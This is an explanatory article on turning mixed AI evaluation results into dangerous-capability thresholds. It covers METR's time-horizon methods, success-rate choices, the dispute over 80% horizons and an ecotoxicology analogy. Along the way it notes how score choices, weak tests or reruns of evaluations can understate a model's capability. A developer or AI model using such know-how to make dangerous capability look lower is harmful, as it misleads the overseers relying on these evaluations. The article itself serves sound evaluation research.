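# Setting AI capability thresholds from the spread of results across evaluation tasks

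## What is a capability threshold, and what does an evaluation suite measure?

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability in an AI model at which the model's developer must add safeguards or halt. The developer or a regulator sets this level in advance. Dangerous abilities include helping a user make a biological weapon and breaking into computer networks. Safety frameworks from Amazon, Microsoft, NVIDIA, Cohere and other companies appear in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Many promises in such frameworks are if-then commitments, under which the company takes a stated measure if a model reaches a stated capability.

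Testers look for the capability by giving the model tasks. It completes some every time, a few occasionally, and others never. The threshold is a single level of capability that triggers a duty, so someone has to decide from these mixed results whether the model has reached it.

### Capability and risk

A risk threshold directly limits the likelihood and severity of harm. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives examples from older industries. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. In the UK nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above one in ten thousand per plant-year and broadly acceptable below one in a million.

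Capability thresholds do not quantify harm. Koessler and colleagues call capability an imperfect proxy for risk, because a model that can do something dangerous may still cause little damage if few malicious people have access to it or if society's defences hold. They still recommend that companies rely mainly on capability thresholds for now, because testers can measure a model's capabilities more reliably than anyone can estimate the chance of a catastrophe from few past incidents.

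Risk thresholds can help to set capability thresholds. Koessler and colleagues propose that a regulator or company first decide how much risk it will accept, then draw up a risk model, which maps the paths from an AI model's abilities to harm, and use it to find the level of ability at which risk would exceed that limit. In an invented example, a regulator accepts at most a 1% yearly chance that a new AI model leads to a successful attack of a certain kind, and analysts expect ten groups a year to attempt one with the model's help. The model may then add about 0.1 percentage points to each group's chance of success, and the capability threshold is the level of ability above which it would add more. If a hundred groups make the attempt, the limit for each falls to about 0.01 points.

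Nobody knows the number of groups with much confidence, which is roughly why Koessler and colleagues want risk thresholds to inform capability thresholds but not determine them. But they also thought in 2024 that companies mostly considered whether a capability could possibly lead to large-scale harm, leaving out how likely that harm was, and that this might produce thresholds stricter than the risk warranted.

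Experts give the idea mild support. Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, put 98 statements to 166 experts, who rated them from −2 (strong disagreement) to 2 (strong agreement). The use of risk thresholds to set capability thresholds averaged 0.56. A statement that the limits of existing model evaluations make capability thresholds hard to set and evaluate averaged 1.21. (Schuett is also a co-author of the proposal, and not every expert answered every question.)

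Schuett and colleagues note that some practitioners use "capability threshold" to mean an ability together with the safeguards that suit it, while others mean only the ability and treat safeguards as the response. The narrower meaning is easier to test but still ambiguous. According to *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026), industry thresholds often do not specify whether they refer to the model's raw capability or to its capability in a particular setting, such as when a novice or an expert attacker uses it. A company that tests without experts may then underestimate the risk.

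### What makes a threshold usable

Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?*, write as practitioners who build security tests at the firm Pattern Labs. They ask that a capability threshold have three properties:

1. It is reasonably convenient to measure. If the threshold is "high-school level", at least an expert should be able to tell what that means.
2. It corresponds strongly to a threat model, meaning an account of who might use the model to do what harm. There should be a reason to think that a model at this level makes the harm more likely.
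3. It is reasonably easy to resolve. Experts who look at the results should agree on whether the model has crossed it.

They put most weight on the last, which is why they settle the threshold at the design stage. Disagreement over the threshold is a nuisance while the tests are being designed, but much worse during the final assessment. Koessler and colleagues, writing about risk thresholds, say that a company has strong incentives to find in hindsight that the risk was acceptable. They add that setting a limit in advance does not remove the incentive, because the company can still gain by producing a low risk estimate. The equivalent temptation with a capability threshold is to run weak tests.

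Gekker and colleagues consider a decision maker who fears that software developers at critical infrastructure, with no security training, might use AI to attack it from inside. They set the threshold at the AI system being able to write code that moves through the internal network and causes damage "10% of the time". This is far more definite than "dangerous hacking ability", but it could describe either a system that succeeds in one attempt in ten on any network or one that always succeeds on a tenth of networks and never on the rest. Testers need several attempts at each of several tasks to tell these apart.

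### Tasks, runs and suites

A task is one self-contained piece of work with a stated rule for scoring it. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, adds in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that the work must not split trivially into independent pieces. For example, a thousand one-hour maths problems are a one-hour task done a thousand times, not a thousand-hour task.

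A run is one attempt by a model at a task. The AI developer Anthropic calls this a trial and makes several because a model's output varies between attempts. The task success rate is the share of runs in which the model completes the task. A suite is a set of tasks whose results testers interpret together. Gekker and colleagues use the word in connection with a specific decision about risk. A suite's spread is the distribution of results across its tasks.

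Here is an invented suite of six security tasks, with five runs each.

| Task | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Run 5 | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Explain what a short program does | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass | 100% |
| B. Find a well-known flaw in a small program | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass | 100% |
| C. Find a new flaw in a small program | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass | 80% |
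| D. Find a new flaw in a large program | fail | pass | fail | fail | pass | 40% |
| E. Take control of a test server | fail | fail | fail | fail | fail | 0% |
| F. Cross a test network without detection | fail | fail | fail | fail | fail | 0% |

The model passed 16 of the 30 runs, or 53%. To use such a figure, testers need a pass mark, which is the score on this suite that they will take as a sign that the capability threshold may be near or crossed. The threshold concerns what the model can do in the world, so testers are assuming a link between it and the pass mark, and they have to justify that assumption. The link also depends on the threat model, so a model that succeeds at 5% of tasks may or may not be dangerous, as Gekker and colleagues point out.

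Testers may also multiply the measured score, or divide the limit, by a number called a safety factor to allow for what the test did not capture.

### Spread between runs and spread between tasks

Two different things make the results in the table scatter. Task D came out differently from one run to the next although the task stayed the same, which is spread between runs. Tasks A and F differed from each other however often the model tried, which is spread between tasks. For pass-or-fail results with equal numbers of runs the two add up exactly. If *p* is the success rate of a task and *m* is the average of *p* over the suite, then

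*m*(1 − *m*) = average of *p*(1 − *p*) + variance of *p*

The left side is the total variance of the 30 results. On the right, the average is the part that comes from differences between runs, and the variance is the part that comes from differences between tasks. For the table, this gives 0.249 = 0.067 + 0.182, so differences between tasks make up 73% of the total.

Running each task more times reduces the uncertainty from variation between runs, but not the uncertainty from the choice of tasks. The score of 53% would have a standard error of about 5 percentage points if the testers repeated the evaluation on the same six tasks, and about 19 if they drew six other tasks of the same general sort. A hundred runs per task would cut the first error to about 1 point and leave the second roughly unchanged.

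In real suites, the choice of tasks also adds more uncertainty to a model's score than rerunning the model does. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested seven current models five times each on 100 software engineering tasks written by engineers from the talent network Toptal. The 95% intervals were ±3.3 to ±5.5 points for the choice of tasks and ±0.4 to ±1.9 points for rerunning the models on the same tasks. In *L2-Bench* (2026), a test of language-teaching ability with 1,000 tasks and three runs of each, differences between tasks accounted for 85–92% of the variance used to calculate the standard error of a model's score.

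Two sets of questions can have the same average score but different kinds of spread. *New Report*, a February 2026 overview from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), compares two sets on which a group of models averaged roughly 83%. One set consists of word problems about small tables, and the other consists of logical arguments to judge valid or invalid. The models were more consistent on each individual table question than on each logic question, but their results varied more from one table question to another. NIST also distinguishes accuracy on the fixed set of questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Two models may differ significantly on the fixed set but not on the wider population. A danger threshold usually concerns the wider population, since an attacker's tasks will not be limited to the test questions.

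Testers cannot separate the two kinds of spread with a single run per task, yet *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) reports that most researchers run an agent only once per task. Each column of the table above, taken alone, gives a score of 33%, 50% or 67%.

METR describes a model by its time horizon, the length of task, in skilled human working time, at which it predicts that the model will succeed at a stated rate. The 50% time horizon for OpenAI's GPT-5 was about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. These results don't show that success or failure on a task is certain, because METR usually runs each task six times, and a model with a 90% chance of success would pass all six runs slightly more than half the time. Still, much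 of the 50% reflects which tasks GPT-5 could do, and chance variation between runs explains only part of it. If an attacker needs one of the tasks that the model always completes, the 50% figure badly understates how much the model can help.

### Which way caution points

Whether it is worse to overestimate or underestimate a model depends on how the estimate will be used. A company buying a coding tool loses if it overestimates the tool, so a careful buyer leans toward a lower estimate. *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) is written with this kind of user in mind. It defines capability as success on a single attempt and contrasts it with the consistent success over repeated attempts that deployment requires.

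For a danger threshold, underestimating a model's capability is the more serious error, so careful testers round their estimates up. Koessler and colleagues argue for a margin of safety that grows with the severity and irreversibility of the harm. But Gekker and colleagues warn that an overly strict evaluation can needlessly restrict a useful model, and may have lost its credibility by the time a real risk emerges.

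Which of two models looks more capable can depend on whether we count the tasks each model solves at least once or the tasks it solves on every run. Vrdoljak and colleagues found that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 earned full credit at least once on 47 of 100 tasks and on all five runs for 9. For OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, the counts were 36 and 15. Vrdoljak and colleagues suggest that a user who can make several attempts and check them would favour Opus, while one who needs a single attempt to be right would value Astra's reliability. An attacker who has time to spare and can tell when an attempt has worked is like the first user, so the at-least-once counts are the relevant ones, unless one failed attempt would expose the attacker. These are ordinary engineering tasks, not tests of dangerous ability, but the same choice arises for any suite with repeated runs.

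Habits of caution from product testing can therefore mislead a safety team. METR publishes time horizons at both 50% and 80% success, and the 80% figure for a given model is shorter. Switching to the 80% figure is more cautious for a buyer, but a safety team that switches without lowering its limit becomes less cautious, because a model must then be more capable to reach that limit.

### Summarise, adjust, compare, act

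Setting a capability threshold from task results always takes the same four steps, and the invented suite is enough to show how much depends on each.

Testers first summarise the results in one number. The average success rate was 53%, but they could equally report the share of tasks the model completed at least once (67%) or on every run (33%). They then adjust the number for what the test did not capture. A safety factor of 1.5 raises the average from 53% to 80%.

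Next they compare the result with the pass mark. If the pass mark is an average of 60%, the raw score of 53% falls below it, but the adjusted score is well above it. Dividing the pass mark by 1.5 instead leads to the same conclusion, since 53% exceeds 40%.

Last, the developer acts on the result. If it has promised not to release any model over the pass mark until stronger safeguards are in place, it must delay the release. If it has promised only to investigate further, it runs another round of tests after the same 80% result.

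## How is a spread of task results reduced to one capability score?

The simplest capability score is the average of the task success rates, which was 53% for the invented suite of six security tasks. Calculating it does not require testers to decide which tasks are harder, but the result depends on the tasks they chose as well as on the model.

### The average success rate

Suppose the testers add four tasks as easy as Task A, which the model always completes. The average rises from 53% to 72%. If they instead add four tasks as hard as Task F, the average falls to 32%. With a pass mark of 60%, the same model would pass with the easy tasks added and fail with the hard ones.

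Weighting helps if the extra tasks are near-duplicates. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025), which introduced METR's time horizons, groups similar tasks into families and weights each task by one over the square root of its family's size. If the four new easy tasks are variants of Task A, this lowers the average from 72% to 61%. Weighting every family equally would bring it back to 53%. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) treats such weights as a choice about what to average over, for example a random task or a random family. An attacker doesn't pick tasks or families at random, so the choice of weights needs to be justified by the threat model.

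Family weights do not correct for difficulty. Of the 170 tasks that Kwa and colleagues used, 66 take a person between 1 and 30 seconds. In one of these, the model only has to pick which of four file names belongs to a shell script. Another seven are research engineering tasks that take eight hours each. The models' success fell steadily as tasks got longer, so a suite with fewer of the very short tasks would have given every model a lower average.

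In an earlier protocol, METR considered using the raw percentage of tasks completed as the score. It thought this would work if the tasks were spread evenly across the levels of dangerous capability needed to complete them. It did not know whether they were, so it grouped the tasks by difficulty instead.

### Adding up levels of difficulty

METR published that protocol in March 2024 as an example of how to test for risks from autonomous AI systems, meaning systems that can carry out a substantial harmful task without waiting for human help. It has seven levels, sorted by how long the tasks take a person. Level 0 runs from 1 to 4 minutes, and each later level covers times four times longer, up to level 6, which runs from 64 to 256 hours. The score takes four steps:

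1. For each task, average the runs to get a success rate.
2. For each level, average the success rates of its tasks.
3. Add up the seven averages. The sum is *L*.
4. Convert *L* to a horizon in hours, *H* = 4^*L* / 60.

The sum corresponds to a length of time. For example, if a model completes every task in levels 0, 1 and 2 but none above, its *L* is 3, and 4³ is 64 minutes, the upper limit of level 2. A real model's success rate falls gradually as tasks get longer, so *H* is the length at which its failures on shorter tasks balance its successes on longer ones. The formula assumes that the model always completes tasks under a minute and never completes tasks over 256 hours.

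Each level has the same total weight however many tasks it contains. Adding four more easy tasks would therefore not change the expected score, whereas it moved the plain average by 19 points. METR wanted this property so that it could improve the suite without resetting every threshold.

The protocol includes some invented success profiles. Two of them, Examples 1 and 4, have fairly similar scores:

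| Level | Time a person needs | Example 1 | Example 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1–4 minutes | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 4–15 minutes | 94% | 70% |
| 2 | 15–60 minutes | 80% | 60% |
| 3 | 1–4 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 4 | 4–16 hours | 10% | 40% |
| 5 | 16–64 hours | 0% | 30% |
| 6 | 64–256 hours | 0% | 20% |
| ***L*** | | **3.34** | **3.70** |
| ***H*** | | **1.7 hours** | **2.8 hours** |

The model in Example 1 never completes a month-long task, and the model in Example 4 completes one in five. METR illustrates level 6 with the task of finding a vulnerability in a network, writing a worm that exploits it, and turning the network into a botnet. Someone worried about cyberattacks would consider these two models very different, but a horizon of 2.8 hours does not look much more alarming than one of 1.7 hours.

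This happens because a gain of 20 percentage points at any level adds 0.2 to *L* and so multiplies *H* by about 1.3, whether the model has gone from 70% to 90% on tasks that take a few minutes or from 0% to 20% on tasks that take a month.

METR says in a footnote that Example 4 should trigger a red flag and that testers should assume the score is misleading. The top two levels had only one or two tasks, so a memorised answer or a scoring bug might produce a profile like this. Testers therefore still have to look at the spread after calculating the score. The protocol asks them to check that success approaches 100% on the easiest tasks and falls as tasks get harder, and that a few tasks do not dominate the score.

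METR also considered using the model's best result, or whether the model completed a dangerous task at least once, but rejected both mainly because they are noisy. A single memorised task could distort the best result, and an at-least-once rule makes it easier for a developer to rerun the evaluation until it gets the result it wants.

Averaging over runs can understate risk, because a model that can do something dangerous 10% of the time may already be dangerous. METR granted that going from 0% to 10% should count for more than going from 70% to 80%. It defended averaging on the grounds that most tasks in the suite are routine steps, and that an autonomous system would have to chain dozens of them together to gather resources and become hard to shut down. If each step succeeds 10% of the time, even three steps in a row would succeed only once in a thousand attempts. METR accepted that this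 reasoning does not hold for a task like building a bioweapon, where one success among many parallel attempts is enough. On such tasks, METR would have wanted to give the model about ten times the budget and let the model decide how to divide its attempts.

### The one-hour bound

A developer also needs to know which scores call for which safeguards. METR had no overall mapping that it felt able to defend, but it did offer what it called "a very conservative" bound. If a model's horizon *H* is below one hour, METR thought it unlikely that any of the following would carry more than a 0.1% risk of catastrophic harm: holding the model's weights, using it inside the company, deploying it, or building an improved version with up to four times the effective compute. (Effective compute is the computation used in training, adjusted for improvements in algorithms.)

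An hour corresponds to an *L* of 2.95, or just under three levels. The fourfold scale-up is a safety buffer, since a developer could train one larger model before testing again. METR chose the 0.1% by judgement rather than calculation.

The bound also covers only risks from autonomous systems. METR points out that an extraordinarily persuasive model could be very dangerous and still score badly if it was not very good at using a computer. The protocol does not cover the risk of a model giving novices expert advice on weapons either.

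A tester claiming that a model is below a threshold has to allow for noise in the score. In METR's example, if the score's 95% confidence interval includes the threshold, the tester either reruns all the tasks until the interval excludes it or treats the model as above it. But more runs do not reduce the uncertainty from having only one or two tasks at the top. METR did not consider the exact confidence level very important, because it expected most of the uncertainty to be about whether the threshold was in the right place.

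Leading models passed the one-hour bound in 2025, at least on METR's later measure. Falling below the bound was a reason to be reassured about weak models. That reason no longer applies to the leading models, but this does not show that they are dangerous.

### A curve fitted to task length

METR's later method does away with levels and uses the length of each task directly. Kwa and colleagues paid skilled people to attempt the tasks and took the geometric mean of the successful times as a task's length. (Where they had no usable times, they relied on researchers' estimates.) They scored each of the model's runs as a pass or a fail, then fitted a curve for the probability *p* that the model completes a task of length *t*:

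*p*(*t*) = logistic(*b*(log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*))

The logistic function, logistic(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^−*x*), rises smoothly from 0 to 1 and equals one half when *x* is 0. So *h* is the length at which the model has a 50% chance of success, and *b* controls how quickly that chance falls each time the length doubles. Fitting finds the *h* and *b* that make the observed passes and failures most likely, using the family weights described above.

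Testers can then read off a time horizon at any success rate *q*, by finding the length at which the curve crosses *q*:

horizon at *q* = *h* × 2^(ln((1 − *q*)/*q*) / *b*)

METR does this at 50% and 80%. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model from OpenAI, METR reported a 50% horizon of 162 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 30 minutes. These two numbers determine the curve:

- From 30 to 162 minutes is log₂(162/30) = 2.43 doublings.
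- At 80% success, ln((1 − *q*)/*q*) is −1.39, so *b* = 1.39/2.43, or about 0.57.
- At 10% success the logarithm is 2.20, and 2.20/0.57 is 3.86 doublings above *h*.
- The 10% horizon is therefore 162 × 2^3.86, or about 2,350 minutes, which is 39 hours.

No task in METR's suite is longer than about 30 hours, and METR's current results page marks any measurement above 16 hours as unreliable. The 39-hour estimate of the 10% horizon is therefore an extrapolation, and the slope of the curve behind it is uncertain. METR's 95% interval for the 80% horizon ran from 9 to 80 minutes. If we hold the 50% horizon at 162 minutes, the 10% horizon is about 260 hours when the 80% horizon is 9 minutes, and about 8 hours when it is 80 minutes.

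When success falls smoothly, the fitted curve and the 2024 formula give nearly the same result. For example, if a model followed the curve above exactly and the testers had spread their tasks evenly over the seven levels, *L* would be 3.66 and *H* about 161 minutes, almost the same as the 50% horizon. The methods differ mainly when success does not fall smoothly, as in Example 4.

#### How far the curve depends on the tasks

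Because the curve accounts for task length, adding easy tasks does not automatically raise *h*. The choice of tasks still affects *h*, however, because tasks of the same length are not equally hard for a model. When METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 to 228 tasks, the 50% horizon of GPT-5 rose from 138 to 214 minutes, while that of a late-2023 version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes. METR attributed such changes mainly to the new tasks and random noise. The new estimates generally lay within the old confidence intervals, which were wide.

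*How to game the METR plot*, a LessWrong post from December 2025, makes the related complaint that the original suite has just 14 tasks between 1 and 4 hours long. Frontier models' horizons in 2025 fell within that range.

The same method works on other kinds of task, with the same caveat. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applied it to a collection of mathematical programming puzzles and found the horizons useful for ranking models. It treats them as summaries of one benchmark, dependent on the human baseline, the family of tasks and the mix of attempts. It also treats the logistic curve as a convenient shape rather than an explanation of how models fail.

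Equal ratios between horizons may not mean equal steps in capability either. Nguyen and Fithian refitted METR's data for 26 models, allowing a curved relationship between a task's difficulty and the time humans take to do it. They found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are about equally difficult for models. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their versions predicted results on unseen families of tasks better than the straight-line version on all 12 of their measures, and much of the gain came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. If they are right, applying a safety factor of ten to a horizon is much less cautious in some parts of the scale than in others.

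#### What failures on easy tasks do to the curve

A curve with two parameters cannot fit the easy and hard ends of a task suite separately. METR (2026) warns that its 20% and 80% horizons are therefore not fully independent of its 50% horizon, and that a model's 80% horizon can fall when the model improves on hard tasks.

Failures on short tasks can substantially change a model's measured horizon. METR (2026) altered the results of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 so that the model succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although the altered record was strictly better, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while the 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over 2 hours. A logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so the fit can only accommodate occasional failures on them by becoming shallower. A shallower curve then predicts more success on long tasks, where there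 is little data to constrain it.

By METR's formula, the 10% horizon would have fallen much further, from roughly 500 hours to roughly 90. Neither number is a credible measurement, but the gap between them shows that careless slips on trivial tasks could make a model look several times more capable at the low success rates a safety team might care about. Other reasonable curves that METR tried mostly lower recent models' 50% horizons and often raise their 80% horizons.

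### The choice of success rate

Irregular's *Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results* (2025) proposes a simpler way to read a score from a curve. Irregular is the trading name of Pattern Labs, where Gekker and colleagues work. Its testers group evaluations by difficulty level, calculate the share of successful attempts at each level, and plot the results. The model's capability level is the difficulty where the line crosses a success rate set in advance (Irregular's example is 10%). The method needs only an agreed order of difficulty, not human completion times or a logistic curve.

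METR's two invented profiles show how much depends on the rate. The table gives the hardest level at which each model still reaches it.

| Success rate required | Example 1 | Example 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 15–60 minutes | 1–4 minutes |
| 50% | 1–4 hours | 1–4 hours |
| 10% | 4–16 hours | 64–256 hours |

At a success threshold of 80%, the model in Example 1 looks more capable, and at 50% the two are level. At 10%, the model in Example 4 is far ahead, and its success rate stays above 10% even on the suite's longest tasks. Irregular's 10% rule would therefore detect successes on month-long tasks that can't be seen in METR's sum, while an 80% rule would rank the models in the wrong order for most safety purposes.

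The choice of rate also acts as a hidden safety factor. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the curve gives these horizons:

| Success rate | Time horizon | Multiple of the 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 30 minutes | 0.19 |
| 50% | 2.7 hours | 1 |
| 20% | 14.6 hours | 5.4 |
| 10% | 39 hours | 14.5 |

Suppose a developer has promised to act when a model's horizon reaches 8 hours. This model's 50% horizon is well below that limit, but its 10% horizon is nearly five times the limit. Moving from 50% to 10% multiplies the horizon by 14.5, though nobody has had to justify that factor. The factor also varies between models because it depends on the slope. If *b* were 1 instead of 0.57, the factor would be only 4.6.

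A varying factor can be reasonable, since a shallow curve may mean that a model has scattered successes on long tasks, which a safety team would want to give extra weight. But it may also mean that the model made silly mistakes on short tasks, and the slope alone does not distinguish the two. Anyone who sets an explicit safety factor at least has to justify its size.

The right success rate to require presumably depends on the threat. An attacker who has an independent 10% chance of success on each attempt, and loses nothing by failing, has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. A rule that requires 50% success would be much too lax for this attacker. If the model instead always succeeds on 10% of tasks and always fails on the rest, retrying a failed task does not help, but an attacker who can choose among targets may be able to pick one that requires only tasks the model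 can do.

Low success rates are hard to measure. If a model can complete one in ten of the possible tasks at some level, and the suite has five tasks at that level, there is a 59% chance that the model can do none of the five. With 20 tasks, the chance is still 12%. METR estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 highly diverse tasks for each range of lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them mislabelled or broken. By the same reasoning, a 1% horizon would probably require a similar number.

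### The dispute over 80% horizons

In February 2026, a critic outside METR claimed that the 80% horizons overstate what models can do by roughly a factor of ten (Moss, 2026, *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*).

Moss distinguishes two meanings of an 80% horizon. A "typical" horizon is the length at which the model would complete a task of average difficulty for its length 80% of the time. A "marginal" horizon is the length at which it would complete a randomly chosen task 80% of the time. These differ because tasks of the same length vary in difficulty. If the model has an 80% chance of completing a task of average difficulty, its chance on a harder task can be up to 80 percentage points lower, but its chance on an easier one can be at most 20 points higher.

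In an invented example, a model has an 80% chance of completing a task of average difficulty for its length. Half of the tasks of that length are easier by a fixed amount on the logistic scale, which raises its chance to 97%, and half are harder by the same amount, which lowers it to 35%. Its average across these tasks is 66%, so tasks that it completes 80% of the time on average must be shorter. There is no such gap at 50%, because the same shifts give 88% and 12%, which average 50%.

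Moss fitted a statistical model that gives every task its own difficulty. For Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Moss estimated a typical 80% horizon of 21 minutes and a marginal one of 0.8 minutes. METR had reported about 15 minutes. Moss thought METR's method computed roughly the typical horizon, and argued that the marginal horizon is the one that matters for predicting success on a random task.

The premise about difficulty is sound, because models find some tasks much easier than others of the same length. Nguyen and Fithian checked how often all of a model's runs at a task had the same result. If the simple curve were correct for every task and the runs were independent, this would have happened for about 60% of model-task pairs, but it happened for 83%.

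METR's horizons may still reflect differences in difficulty among tasks of the same length. In a comment on the post, someone from METR's side replied that the fit at, say, one hour includes every run at every task of that length, hard or easy. METR never calculates an average difficulty for a given length, so it could not have produced a typical horizon. For the latest model in Moss's first version, probably Claude Opus 4.5, METR's 80% horizon was 42 minutes, while Moss's typical horizon was 110 minutes and the marginal horizon was 5 minutes.

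Alexander Barry, a statistician who does some work with METR, agreed with Moss that the marginal horizon is the right target. But he argued that a curve fitted without separate task difficulties still reflects the variation, because the hard tasks make the curve shallower. His own model, which includes task difficulties, gave 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's for recent leading models.

Barry guessed that the disagreement arose because Moss had counted errors in the human times as differences in difficulty. Many long tasks have only an estimated time. In the 2026 suite, METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. Barry recalled hearing that, for some tasks with both estimated and measured times, only about 60% of the estimates were within a factor of three of the measured average. A three-hour task recorded as taking one hour will look unusually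 hard for its length. Barry therefore calculated his horizons using only tasks that people had completed.

Moss conceded that it was wrong to call METR's approach typical, but he did not think it clearly corresponded to the marginal horizon either. He also accepted that the estimated times could explain why his marginal figures were so short. He thought that 80% horizons in general still depended heavily on prior assumptions.

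Barry's argument seems stronger. METR regresses success on task length across all the tasks, which is an attempt to estimate the marginal success rate, even if the logistic curve fits that rate imperfectly. Later work by Nguyen and Fithian also supports his argument. They define the horizon as an average over tasks of equal length, and one of their statistical models gives each task its own difficulty and then averages over the differences. For the most capable AI models, the resulting curves nearly match those of a simple logistic fit that uses one slope for all AI models. This would be surprising if leaving out task difficulty caused a tenfold error.

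A developer relying on METR's 80% horizons would act too early if the horizons were ten times too long. Acting too late is the more serious error, and the developer would do that if Barry is right that the horizons are half as long as they should be.

At low success rates, the variation that Moss described raises the average success rate instead of lowering it. Suppose a model has a 10% chance on a task of average difficulty at a given length, and half the tasks of that length are easier and half harder by the same amounts as before. Its chances are then 45% and 1.5%, which average 23%. A safety team that looked only at typical tasks would therefore underestimate the model's success rate on long tasks by more than half, and an attacker who could pick out the easier ones would succeed 45% of the time.

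## How do ecotoxicologists set a limit from results that differ between species?

Chemical regulators have a problem much like that of an AI tester with mixed task results. They want a single limit on the concentration of a chemical in rivers and lakes, but some species tolerate far more of it than others, and nobody can test them all. A regulator may have results for only three species. Canada alone has about 80,000 known plant and animal species, according to the Government of Canada's *Species sensitivity distributions for water quality guidelines and ecological risk assessment*.

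Ecotoxicologists, who study the effects of chemicals on living things in the environment, usually divide a measured concentration by a factor. If they have results for enough species, they fit a curve to those results and divide a low percentile of the curve by a factor instead.

### The application factor

A short toxicity test typically lasts two to four days and gives the LC50, the concentration that kills half the animals. In a long test, toxicologists follow animals through growth and reproduction to find the highest concentration that causes no unacceptable harm. This takes more than a year with some fish, so toxicologists have results from many more short tests than long ones.

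In a 1967 paper on two pesticides, Donald Mount and Charles Stephan proposed linking the two kinds of test through an application factor, which is the safe long-term concentration divided by the LC50. Suppose one fish species has an LC50 of 1,000 micrograms per litre (µg/L) and breeds normally at up to 20 µg/L, so its factor is 20/1,000, or 1/50. If another species has an LC50 of 300 µg/L but hasn't been through a long test, multiplying 300 by 1/50 gives an estimated safe concentration of 6 µg/L.

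This works only if the ratio is similar in both species. Mount and Stephan later helped to write the US Environmental Protection Agency's rules for setting water quality limits, *Guidelines for Deriving Numerical National Water Quality Criteria* (Stephan, Mount and colleagues, 1985). The *Guidelines* observe that the ratio seems constant across species for some chemicals but rises or falls with the LC50 for others. If the ratios vary more than tenfold with no apparent pattern, it may be impossible to set a limit.

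Stephan and colleagues use the inverse of the application factor, which they call the acute-chronic ratio (50 in the example), partly to avoid confusion with a safety factor. An application factor converts one kind of sensitivity into another, while a safety factor adds a margin beyond the known or estimated sensitivity. The European term "assessment factor" covers both.

### The species sensitivity distribution

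An application factor does not show how sensitive the untested species are. For that, ecotoxicologists use a species sensitivity distribution, a curve fitted to the concentrations at which a chemical harms different species. The procedure has five steps:

1. Test several species from different groups, such as fish, insects and algae.
2. Take one concentration for each species. This is often the no observed effect concentration (NOEC), the highest tested concentration at which the organisms did not differ significantly from untreated ones.
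3. Fit a curve to the logarithms of these concentrations, usually a normal distribution.
4. Read off the 5th percentile, called the HC5, for "hazardous concentration for 5% of species".
5. Divide the HC5 by an assessment factor. The result is the predicted no-effect concentration, or PNEC.

For an invented chemical, let the NOECs of ten species be 2, 5, 8, 12, 20, 30, 50, 80, 150 and 400 µg/L. Their base-10 logarithms have a mean of 1.41 and a standard deviation of 0.70. In a normal distribution, 5% of values lie more than 1.645 standard deviations below the mean, so

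log₁₀ HC5 = 1.41 − 1.645 × 0.70 = 0.26

and the HC5 is about 1.8 µg/L. An assessment factor of 5 gives a PNEC of 0.36 µg/L.

The meaning of the HC5 depends on which concentrations were used to fit the curve. If they were LC50s, the HC5 is only below the LC50 of 95% of species, as *Use of the Species Sensitivity Distribution Approach* (2021) points out. Many animals could still die at that concentration.

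A small or noisy experiment may miss a real effect, which raises the NOEC and makes the chemical look safer. The NOEC also has to be one of the concentrations that the experimenter happened to test.

Fitting one symmetrical curve to all the species can make the limit stricter when one species is more tolerant. If the toughest species in the example tolerated 40,000 µg/L instead of 400, the wider spread would stretch the curve in both directions, and the HC5 would fall from 1.8 to 0.45 µg/L. The limit would be four times stricter, even though the chemical would be no more harmful to any species.

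### The US procedure

The US procedure avoids this problem by fitting only the sensitive end of the distribution. Stephan and colleagues require short-term tests on at least one species in each of eight animal families. For fresh water, these must include:

- the salmon family, a second family of bony fish, and a third family of vertebrates or their near relatives, such as an amphibian
- a crustacean that drifts in open water and one that lives on the bottom
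- an insect
- a family from another major group, such as molluscs or segmented worms
- a family from any further insect order or major group.

Toxicologists average the results for each species, and then for each genus, using geometric means. Species in the same genus tend to have similar sensitivities, so this prevents a much-studied genus from dominating the result. They rank the *N* genera from most to least sensitive and give the genus with rank *R* a cumulative probability *P* = *R*/(*N* + 1). They then select the four genera with *P* closest to 0.05, which are always the four most sensitive unless there are at least 59 genera. Finally, they fit a line through these four points, with the logarithm of the concentration on one axis and √*P* on the other, and read off the concentration at *P* = 0.05. This is the Final Acute Value. (The square root comes from assuming that the logarithms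 follow a triangular distribution.)

Stephan and colleagues give an example in which the four lowest values are 0.4, 4.8, 6.2 and 6.4. With eight genera, the Final Acute Value is 0.20, half the lowest measured value. The most sensitive of eight genera has a *P* of 1/9, or 11%, so the line has to continue below the data to reach 5%. With sixteen genera and the same four lowest values, the Final Acute Value more than doubles, to 0.44. The resistant genera affect the result only through their number.

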